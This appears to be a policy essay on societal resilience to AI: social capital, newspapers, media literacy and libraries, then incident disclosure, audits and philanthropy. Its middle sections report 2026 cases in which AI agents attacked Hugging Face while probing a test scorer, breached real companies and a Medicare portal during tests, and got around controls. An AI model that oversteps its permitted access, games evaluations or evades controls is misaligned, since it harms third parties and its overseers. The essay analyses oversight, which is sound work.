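Aldrich also argues that these places are more cost-effective than seawalls. He estimates that an extra metre of seawall might save 40 older people for $5 million, while one new library, park or hall might save 26 for $1 million. The second estimate is hard to follow. His statistical model predicts that the death rate falls by 0.15 when a neighbourhood gains one site for every 1,000 residents. If that means 0.15 percentage points, saving 26 lives would require a population of about 17,000 older residents (26 / 0.0015), and therefore at least 17 new sites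 rather than one. A wall to protect them all might also cost more than $5 million, so it is unclear which option is cheaper.

Evidence about individuals is also mixed. *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* reports what happened to 860 older people on the Japanese coast whom researchers had surveyed seven months before the tsunami. On the day it hit, 33 of them died. Those with more social connections were, if anything, more likely to die, though the difference could have been due to chance. People with close friends may have gone to help them. Over the next 38 months, those who often saw other people died at less than half the rate of those who did not (a hazard ratio of 0.46). Frail people tend to go out less, so some of that difference may reflect their health.

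In Ofunato, one of the damaged towns, older residents ran a new community centre after the disaster. Lee, Aldrich and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 people for *Social capital building interventions and self-reported post-disaster recovery in Ofunato, Japan* (2022) and found that active participants reported a better recovery than similar residents who stayed away. The study at least examined something a funder could pay for. But the participants had chosen to join, they judged their own recovery, and one of the researchers came from Ibasho, the organisation behind the project.

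Close ties also leave people out. *From goods to goats*, a study of livelihoods after Nepal's 2015 earthquake, cites research showing that social capital alone is not enough to make a neighbourhood resilient. It adds that communities trust and accept only some of their residents. A newcomer may get little help in a village where everyone else is close.

### The Chicago heat wave

More than 700 people, most of them old and poor, died in a few days of extreme heat in Chicago in July 1995. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg (2001) drew on observation and interviews in the affected districts and at city agencies for *Dying Alone*. He argued that the heat was so deadly because of how people lived, with more old people living alone, for example.

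Klinenberg's best-known evidence, in a 2002 book, compares two adjoining districts. North Lawndale had 19 heat deaths, or about 40 per 100,000 residents, while Little Village had three, or fewer than 4 per 100,000. Yet The American Prospect's *Heat Wave*, a review of the book, notes that both were poorer than the city as a whole and had almost the same number of older people living alone. Klinenberg attributed the difference to Little Village's busy shops and streets, which gave older people a reason to go out and somewhere cool to go, whereas North Lawndale had lost many of its businesses and residents. An essay on the website Revitalization extends the argument to Auburn Gresham, which kept its shops, churches and block clubs, and where residents knew which older neighbours to check on.

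The tenfold difference is based on only 22 deaths, and the two neighborhoods also differed in other ways. For example, Little Village was largely Latino and North Lawndale largely Black, and they had different histories of investment and crime.

*Heat-related deaths during the July 1995 heat wave in Chicago* compared 339 people who died with 339 people of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. The odds of death were 6.7 times as high for people who did not leave home each day and 2.3 times as high for those who lived alone. This supports the idea that isolation is dangerous, although illness can also keep people at home and raise their risk of death. Because each pair came from the same neighbourhood, the study cannot show why some neighbourhoods did better than others.

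Christopher Browning, Kathleen Cagney and their colleagues later examined that question with data from across the city. According to Ohio State University, they found that most deaths occurred in poorer neighbourhoods, and that the state of local businesses was more strongly linked to deaths than crime or visible disorder. Boarded-up shops, bars and liquor stores gave older people little reason to go out. This supports Klinenberg's account, but the evidence is about streets with decent shops. A library might have the same effect, though nobody in this debate has measured it.

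### When a local newspaper closes

Researchers have studied newspaper closures mainly for their effect on local government. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy compared American counties that had lost a newspaper with similar counties that had not. After a closure, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. At the upper end, a town that borrowed $10 million would pay an extra $11,000 a year. The paper's explanation is that lenders charge more when no reporter is watching how officials spend the money.

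Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido found that after the *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, fewer candidates ran for local office in the Kentucky suburbs that had depended on it, incumbents became more likely to win, and fewer people voted. They studied only one newspaper, and their estimates are imprecise. Both studies come closer to causal evidence than the comparisons of trust between countries, because they follow places before and after a specific event. They suggest that a newspaper helps people keep watch on officials, but neither measured how a town without one copes with an emergency.

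A small example of the role of news in a crisis comes from Australia, where Facebook blocked news for eight days in 2021 and disrupted public health messages during the pandemic (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues 2025, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*). But a healthy press can also miss a disaster. *Hot in the City* (Healy 2005), summarising Klinenberg's book, explains that the Chicago heat wave did not immediately produce the kind of pictures a violent catastrophe would have, so the public found it harder to grasp what was happening.

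### Teaching people to spot manipulation

Media literacy is easier to test, since researchers can decide at random who gets the lesson. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported trials in which people read a short list of Facebook's tips for recognising false news. The researchers measured discernment, the gap between how accurate people rated true headlines and false ones. The tips widened this gap by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among well-educated Indians online, but had no detectable effect in a mostly rural part of northern India. The American effect had shrunk a few weeks later.

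Longer courses on misinformation may have more lasting effects. Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues tested a four-month course in a trial with 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Pupils offered the course became better at telling true claims from false ones, and they were still better four months after it ended. Their parents improved as well. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants schools on the AI safety agenda, though the course dealt mainly with health rumours, not convincing AI fakes.

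Another approach, called inoculation or prebunking, warns people about a trick before they meet it. A short video might show how a speaker uses fear to stop listeners from thinking, so that viewers recognise the method when a politician uses it. In a 2022 study, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran such videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at identifying the trick in a test question than people who had not seen the video. In five experiments with almost 12,000 people, published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that text and video warnings could still work after a month, but the effects of games wore off sooner. Reminders helped people remember the lesson.

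So a warning may have to arrive within weeks of the manipulation to be much use as a layer of defence. It can also make people distrust accurate news. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players had become more suspicious of all news without getting better at telling true from false. People with this general suspicion would be less likely to believe a fake evacuation order, but also less likely to follow a real one.

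Nearly all of these trials measure answers to survey questions. They are good causal evidence that teaching can change what people recognise, but it is much less clear how much teaching changes what people do in an emergency.

### Libraries, museums and the arts

There is little evidence that cultural institutions in particular help societies through crises. Aldrich counts libraries together with parks and public halls, so his results could be due entirely to the parks, which might have given people open ground to run to. He also describes ways a library could help, such as offering a cool room in a heat wave, or English lessons and company to people with few contacts. These are good reasons to expect some benefit, but not measurements of it.

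Some causal research has examined libraries, but only in ordinary times. Gregory Gilpin, Ezra Karger and Peter Nencka found that when American towns spent heavily on library buildings, library visits rose by about a fifth and reading scores in nearby schools rose by 0.02 standard deviations, a very small improvement.

Daisy Fancourt and Andrew Steptoe followed 6,710 people over 50 in England for 14 years. In 2019 they reported that those who went to museums, theatres, concerts or similar events every few months or more had a 31% lower risk of dying than those who never went. They adjusted for wealth, illness and many other differences, but people who feel well are more likely to go to the theatre, and adjustment may not fully remove that bias. The study also did not examine crises.

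None of the work described here provides causal evidence that a library, museum, theatre or archive reduces the harm from a disaster, and for museums and theatres it doesn't show a correlation either. A researcher could get better evidence by comparing deaths among older people during later heat waves in towns that narrowly won a grant for a new library and towns that narrowly missed one. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think that a library might save lives, but not to estimate how many.

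### When more trust is dangerous

Even if trust helps, more of it is not always better. Casey describes a study of COVID-19 in which infections peaked early in countries with either low or high trust between people. A trusting public also does what its government asks, which protects people only if the government is right. Trust in an AI system likewise helps only if the system is reliable.

Surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 66% said they used AI at least fairly regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% admitted relying on its output without checking it, so asking people whether they trust AI reveals little about whether they are careful with it.

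Trust also varies between institutions. When the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 30 countries in 2023, 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 44% had little or none. In a 2021 survey for the American Alliance of Museums, Americans rated museums as more trustworthy than news organisations or the government. Defenders of museums often cite such results. A museum may have earned this trust through accurate work on subjects such as Roman pottery, so visitors would be unwise to extend it to an exhibition on AI safety that an AI company had paid for and nobody independent had checked.

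These surveys measure how much people trust, but safety depends on whether that trust is warranted. A government can earn trust by becoming more honest or competent, or by publishing evidence that lets people judge it. Some of the advice from Bollyky and colleagues fits this aim, such as giving accurate information early, even when it is incomplete. They also note that during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Liberia trained pastors, imams and young community leaders to visit households and find the sick. Residents already knew these leaders, and the training gave residents good reason to listen to them.

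### A model of trust and scandal

Can a society recover its trust after an AI scandal? Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, approach this question with a mathematical model of people's trust in the AI systems that governments use. In the model, three things determine a person's trust at each step: the trust of the people around them, their own original outlook, and how much controversy they perceive. Controversy in turn depends on past controversy, which fades from memory at a certain rate, and on past trust. With many people the equations are

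T(t+1) = A W T(t) + (I − A) T(1) + B S(t),

S(t+1) = μ + Σ γ^(t−i) [α T(i) + β S(i)],

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t. T is everyone's trust, and T(1) is where it started. S is the controversy they perceive, W records who influences whom, and A and B set how strongly each person reacts to others and to controversy. The number μ is the background rate of controversy, γ is how much of it people remember from one step to the next, β is how far controversy breeds more controversy, and α is how far trust draws attention to it.

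A version with a single person shows how this works. Let x be the distance of trust from its normal level, and y the distance of controversy from its normal level. With invented values (A = 0.5, B = −0.2, α = 0.1, γ = 0.6 and β = 0.2), the equations become

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) − 0.2 y(t),

y(t+1) = 0.1 x(t) + 0.8 y(t).

Suppose newspapers reveal that a city's welfare software has wrongly cut off hundreds of families, which raises y to 1. After three steps y has fallen to 0.47, and trust eventually returns to normal. If controversy generates more controversy, with β raised from 0.2 to 0.5, the 0.8 becomes 1.1. After the same scandal, y then grows to 1.28 in three steps while trust keeps falling. Whether a disturbance fades or grows depends on whether the system's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the disturbance eventually changes at each step, is below or above 1 in size. Raising β increases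 this eigenvalue from 0.7 to about 1.06.

Lai and colleagues conclude that a society with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable, because the normal level of trust does not appear in the two short equations. This is possible, but it follows from their choice of equations, in which a scandal has the same effect whether trust starts high or low. If people who trust an institution forgive its first mistake, the model would need a different equation, and the level of trust might matter.

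Lai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to estimate the model's parameters from real data, and that a stable system may be neither fair nor legitimate. For example, people could keep trusting welfare software that treats them badly. Without field data, the model can show what its assumptions imply and suggest what to measure, such as how long people remember a scandal. It cannot show that any country is close to the dividing line, or that supporting a newspaper would move it further away. More reporting might increase controversy in the short run, though the public is better off knowing about a real fault.

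### How to measure resilience

Gandhi and colleagues want to measure, before any harm from AI occurs, how well a country could cope with it. Their framework sorts measurements into three groups. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a society to harm. Coping capacity covers the means to respond and recover right after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers the policies that reduce the risk over a longer period. So far the framework deals only with cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

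They tried it on Australia with public data. Under vulnerability, they recorded 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. Under coping capacity, they recorded a perfect score for tracking disease outbreaks in real time. Under adaptive capacity, they recorded that only 15% of government bodies met required cybersecurity practices in 2024. Another entry is a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave to the country's health plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. Recent data were hard to find, and without a standard of adequate resilience they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough.

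Much of the Australian data on biological risk comes from the Global Health Security Index. Bollyky and colleagues found that this index was one of several preparedness scores that did not predict COVID-19 outcomes. It might do better against another disease, and incomplete records may have hidden its predictive value. Still, a preparedness score may not predict who will suffer less in a crisis.

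The framework includes AI literacy and preparedness among citizens, but has no indicator for trust, the news media or cultural institutions. Its method could accommodate one. The first step is to name a quality that should matter, such as residents' ability to act on genuine emergency messages and ignore fakes. This ability belongs under coping capacity because people need it as soon as a crisis begins. The second step is to find a measurable proxy for it.

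Suppose a survey shows 500 residents of a town a genuine flood warning and another 500 a realistic fake, and asks what they would do. The indicator could be

D = g − f,

where g is the share who would follow the genuine warning and f is the share who would follow the fake. In one invented town, 90% would follow the genuine warning and 60% the fake, so D is 0.30. In another, the figures are 75% and 15%, so D is 0.60. An ordinary survey of trust would probably favour the first town, but residents of the second are much better at trusting the right message. With samples of this size, each result could be off by about 0.05 in either direction.

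The second town has a weakness too, since a quarter of its residents would ignore a real flood warning. Anyone who used the indicator should therefore publish g and f along with D. They would also have to replace the fakes every year as AI improves, and check after real emergencies whether towns with high scores responded better.

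## Do independent institutions keep AI developers in check?

People who can recognise a genuine warning still need someone to issue it. Public-interest institutions might also make AI safer more directly, by finding out what developers do, publicising it and making sure carelessness has consequences. The argument in Casper's 2025 essay, which reframes AI safety as an endless institutional struggle, depends largely on institutions doing this.

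Casper thinks, given the history of wars and engineering disasters, that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to come from people who were following the best safety practices of their time. His main comparison is with nuclear technology, where engineers have almost solved the technical problem. Power stations reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. Likewise, an obedient AI system would be only as safe as the company or government giving it orders. Casper adds that better alignment may increase the danger, because it speeds up development and makes misuse more effective.

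The reader who disputed Casper's picture of the field also compared the situation to virology. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses with poor precautions, but that doesn't mean it was a waste to invent the strictest kind of containment. The reader argued that some people have to develop safe methods while others get laboratories to use them. Casper answered that he objects only to how much of the field's attention alignment solutions get, not to the solutions themselves. He also thinks it more likely than not that developers are already good enough at alignment.

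This last belief is the weakest part of his position. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI neither intended the attack nor noticed it. An inspector who finds such a fault can't do much about it unless engineers know how to fix it. But the reader's point also partly supports Casper, since a safe method protects nobody if companies can ignore it with little consequence.

An invented calculation shows how scrutiny is supposed to change this. Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $2 million a year and prevent a breach that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. The breach would cost the company $30 million in lost contracts and legal fees, but only if it became public. If outsiders discover one breach in five, the expected cost of doing without the monitoring is

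0.1 × 0.2 × $30 million = $0.6 million,

and a company that cares only about money will not pay for it. If outsiders discover four in five, the expected cost is $2.4 million and the monitoring is worth buying. So the route requires that outsiders can find out what happened, and that the company then loses something.

### Who revealed what in 2026

Hugging Face itself, not a watchdog, revealed that it had been attacked. According to the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It found evidence against its agents on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

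OpenAI afterwards asked independent evaluators to investigate. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and published a 91-page report on the same day in August as OpenAI's own 37-page report. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked, rather than looking for the test's answers, as the press had usually reported.

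OpenAI limited this investigation to the week from 7 to 13 July, although Forlini notes that the events leading up to the attack began in May. OpenAI's own report also omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. However, Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what their report points out.

One commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators, with a law to require it if companies refuse. METR has also asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root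 cause investigations*, METR's requests include running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

The press played a larger part in a case at Google. In a May test by the security firm Irregular, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google argued that the incidents had done no harm and did not warrant an announcement. Jack Cable, who runs a security company, objected that AI models were overstepping their bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

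The public would probably not have known about the breaches without the newspaper's questions. The questions may have changed little else, because Google said it had informed the three companies and the federal authorities. Google also said that the model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Readers could not check this because, as Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports, neither Google nor Irregular would name the companies or the version of Gemini.

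### A parliament asks questions

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model obtained non-public statistics from a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

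On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, but would now inform people even when it had only some of them. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

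Kwon's admission shows that OpenAI disclosed something it might have been able to hide, and how much Australia depended on the company's honesty. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. The committee's reach was also limited. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and the hearing would have had little to discuss if nobody had sent the email.

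OpenAI's behaviour changed. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the committee the company now monitored models in real time during tests and had alerted New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. That alert came the week before the Sydney hearing, so the hearing can't have prompted it, though the publicity in September might have.

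On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to set up a regulator that would evaluate AI models and impose heavy fines, and to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. The recommendation on reporting is more cautious than most headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and adds that the government has not released the review's findings.

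OpenAI will probably escape punishment. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the model's actions broke no existing law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia's institutions have therefore embarrassed OpenAI by publicising the failure, but have not yet penalised it.

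Heavy fines could also backfire by giving companies a reason not to look very hard for their own breaches, and in the Medicare case nobody else was looking. To reduce this risk, the Australian plan is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

### Audits by law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year to check that they are obeying the law and assess their internal controls. They must publish the auditor's report, with redactions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to state officials within 72 hours, as in New York, whereas California allows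 15 days.

Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Much of the audit concerns whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The law sets the topics the framework must cover but lets the developer choose the thresholds, so a developer that promises little might pass easily.

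The same text defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, and disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of such a disaster. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. Journalists could not use freedom of information law to get the reports, so the public will learn less from this law than officials will, even though the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2029.

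The penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI told the Australians it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for past incidents, so the maximum fine for a first violation equals about two days of that spending. Bad publicity from an audit may hurt a developer more than the fine.

The law also needs people who can carry out the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law relies on a profession that does not exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* is more hopeful, arguing that the delay until 2028 gives AI safety experts about a year and a half to build one. Universities could help by training auditors and developing tests for them to use. This may be one of the clearest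 opportunities for a safety funder, since hardly anyone outside AI safety knows enough to teach auditors.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and called it one of the strongest of its kind in the country, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The endorsement would make sense if OpenAI wanted real oversight, preferred one standard to many, or expected to comply without much trouble.

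### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Developers revealed a good deal themselves in 2026. In the week of Google's confirmation, OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed examples of misalignment. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches like those in Australia and said it had found none. It had already disclosed its own incidents from Irregular's tests.

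Most of this candour came after Hugging Face had gone public. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI found the Australian breaches in a review that followed the revelations about Hugging Face, so an outside discovery seems to have prompted the company's search. Hugging Face was a business protecting itself, which makes the episode better evidence for the value of exposure than for that of public-interest institutions.

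Insiders may also help keep developers in check. Anthropic reported a further hacking incident after one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The timing does not show that the resignation caused the disclosure. Still, employees who are ready to speak out need a reporter or an official to tell. The Illinois law forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report violations.

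Watchdogs are even harder to credit with the pauses in AI development. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and announced a broader pause in September. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had caught an agent getting around its controls a few days before the pause. Either kind of incident gives a developer commercial reasons to stop. Businesses will not want agents that might attack their suppliers, and developers can learn little from testing a model that does not stay inside the test environment.

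The White House accord of September 2026 is another doubtful success for outside pressure. Six technology companies accepted internal controls and external auditors, but the Associated Press reported that they had agreed to police themselves. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that objects to an auditor's scrutiny could presumably leave.

Together, the cases are fairly good evidence that outsiders affected what the public knew and when. The evidence that they made companies report faster is weaker. None of this evidence shows that developers now have fewer dangerous incidents than they would have had without a press or a parliament.

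### Why a museum is not a watchdog

The institutions in these cases had specific powers or skills. A reporter could ask Google a question that the company preferred to answer before the story appeared. A parliamentary committee could question an executive in public, and the legislators on it can change the law. The evaluators could read and understand hundreds of transcripts. Courts can make a company pay, although under the Illinois law only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

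A museum, theatre or public library has no particular reason to know what happens inside an AI company. It might hold an exhibition on the Medicare breach, but only after someone else had discovered the breach. The evidence that local government gets worse when a newspaper closes supports paying for reporters, but it doesn't support paying for concert halls.

Cultural organisations gave evidence about copyright at the Australian hearings. AI companies wanted Australia to relax its copyright rules so that they could train models on books and music. The head of the country's recording industry association warned that artists would be the "roadkill" of such a deal. These groups have some influence, since the government has refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption and the companies must negotiate licences with the owners of Australian works. But the groups want fair payment for artists, which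 does not require a company to test its models carefully.

Libraries and archives can play a modest role by keeping dated copies of the safety promises on developers' websites, so that reporters can see what developers have changed. This matters less once a law like the one in Illinois requires large developers to publish and justify material changes. Reading and the arts may also produce citizens who insist on honest government, but that is a much less direct way to improve safety than paying a reporter or an auditor.

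### What a fair test would compare

A test of whether scrutiny works needs an estimate of how many incidents happen, including unreported ones. Counting only the incidents that companies report would be misleading, because effective scrutiny might increase reports at first as companies look harder and hide less.

Two separate searches could provide an estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose a developer's own review finds 60 incidents and outside investigators find 40, 20 of which are also on the developer's list. The developer has found half of the incidents the investigators know about. If it finds about half of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.5 = 120, and 40 of them are unknown to both. The true number could be higher, because both searches tend to find the most conspicuous cases. Researchers could then divide the estimated total by the amount of testing to see whether the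 rate falls as scrutiny increases.

They would also need a comparison with places or companies under less scrutiny. Comparing American states would not work well, because the Illinois law covers any large developer whose models people in Illinois can use. Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold would be better, though there may be too few of them to learn much.

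Comparing countries is a better way to study reporting delays. Once Australia makes reporting compulsory, researchers could measure how much sooner companies tell the victims of a breach, and compare this with the change in a similar country without such a law, much as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with German ones. The second country is needed because OpenAI had begun to report faster before Australia passed any law, so not all of the change in Australia could be credited to the law. If companies responded to the Australian law by reporting faster everywhere, the comparison would underestimate the law's effect.

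## Who pays for this work, and can it stay independent?

One of the richest potential funders of the reporters, auditors and librarians who might help make AI safer is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held. However, the Foundation had only received its stake in a restructuring that October, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of this wealth is on paper, not cash it can give away.

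### Two kinds of grant from the OpenAI Foundation

The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and AI resilience combined, so only part of that money is for resilience. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that when the Foundation made its first grants in December 2025, it had not said how quickly it would spend the rest. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum also has to cover community programmes and work on jobs, for which the Foundation set aside an initial $250 million in May, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*.

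By June the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Zaremba has outlined plans for its four areas. For biosecurity, he wants measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. For cybersecurity, he plans to help important organisations that cannot afford the defences large companies buy. For model safety, the plans include independent institutions to evaluate AI models. The work on young people begins with independent research into how AI affects their learning and relationships.

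Public-interest institutions therefore have a place in the resilience programme if they test models or study harm. Arts organisations and local newsrooms are funded separately, through the People-First AI Fund, which they share with charities that help people with housing, benefits and legal problems. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million from this fund for 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The $50 million is 5% of the $1 billion the Foundation plans to spend in a year.

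The division suggests that the Foundation values theatres and newsrooms mainly for what they do in their communities, and looks elsewhere for protection against AI. Its examples support this reading. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable and to explore an AI "listening companion" for newcomers to jazz. The August Wilson African American Cultural Center in Pittsburgh wants to use AI to reduce paperwork so that staff have more time for artists. These may be good uses of the money, but it is hard to see how either would make an AI system safer or help anyone withstand a dangerous one.

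Some of the grants could have a protective effect anyway. The newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make records of the Hawaii legislature easier to search, which could help residents hold politicians to account. An earlier grant went to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which will train local reporters to use AI responsibly. A reporter who has learned how an AI system invents facts may be quicker to catch an official who relies on such a system. But the Foundation describes both grants as support for using AI well, so anyone counting them as safety work would have to measure their protective effect separately.

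### What OpenAI's own advisers recommended

The community fund grew out of a commission that OpenAI convened in April 2025 to advise its nonprofit. The commission's five members, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations in three months. That July, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) delivered a report that included both culture and safety among ten priorities. It proposed grants for art cooperatives, local museums and regional cultural centres, as well as for independent safety research and outside groups that would try to make AI systems misbehave.

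The commission argued that community music, theatre and teaching can reduce fear and division by helping people understand one another. It wanted libraries and schools to become places where people learn about AI, and proposed AI-free spaces where people could meet and keep local memories alive. It drew these ideas mostly from listening sessions, which are a useful record of what community leaders wanted but provide little evidence that a museum grant would have the intended effect.

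Many of the commission's formal recommendations concerned power. It wanted a board that put the nonprofit's mission first, strong rules on conflicts of interest, and regular public reports showing how outside advice had changed decisions. It asked for long-term grants and for term limits on the officials who hand out money. It also recommended a large emergency fund, designed with community groups, for organisations that were losing other support.

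OpenAI's board thanked the commission and called its work valuable, but did not commit to any particular recommendation. OpenAI announced the first $50 million for nonprofits that month, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* attributes the fund to the commission's advice. As with the proposed emergency fund, recipients may spend the money as they like, but the grants were slower than an emergency fund should be. The first $40.5 million went to 208 organisations in December, almost five months after the report. The Foundation's directors made the recommendations for the remaining $9.5 million.

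The board has changed less. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, counts 11 directors of the Foundation, nine of whom also sit on the board of the business. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second director without a seat on both boards when he joined in September. His appointment met a condition in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, about six weeks before the deadline. The nine who sit on both boards have a duty to the Foundation's mission and also help run a company whose investors want a return.

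The commission had called for an independent report card after a year, covering OpenAI's competitors as well. The critics' version grades only OpenAI. So far, OpenAI has been more willing to follow the commission's advice on giving money away than its advice on sharing control.

### Humanity AI and other foundations

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. Each agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas listed by the MacArthur Foundation, including humanities and culture. They aimed to reduce wealthy developers' control over the technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

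The foundations give part of the $500 million as coordinated grants from their own budgets and pay the rest into a shared fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the total is new money, since a foundation that already supported journalists might count a similar grant towards its share. Finding out would require comparing these grants with each foundation's earlier giving.

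The shared fund announced its first grants, worth more than $18 million, on 12 May 2026. The total includes $3 million for AI Civics, the programme that begins in public libraries, and $10 million for a later open call. The Mellon Foundation also names nine organisations that received $500,000 each. Most study AI policy, campaign for rights or hold companies to account. The only grant described in terms of art went to Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past.

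The MacArthur Foundation's own grants have a similar emphasis. The foundation announced $10 million in support of the initiative, including $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on AI and national security and $1 million for a Pulitzer Center network of journalists who report on the effects of AI.

Culture has a larger role in the open call, which began in September. Humanity AI (2026) invited applications in education, labour, and the arts and humanities, but not in its other two areas, democracy and security. Applicants may propose to build AI, challenge it or develop ways to govern it. The initiative's director, Beth Goldberg, said she hoped to see a better future "with AI or without it". A theatre could presumably apply for money to keep AI out of its productions. The OpenAI Foundation also lets grantees avoid AI, but its fund is for nonprofits that want to explore what AI can do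 for them.

The ten foundations, which formed a coalition to limit the influence of AI developers, will together spend $100 million a year if they spread their money evenly. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity created by one developer's success, plans to spend at least ten times as much in one year, although most of that will go to other causes.

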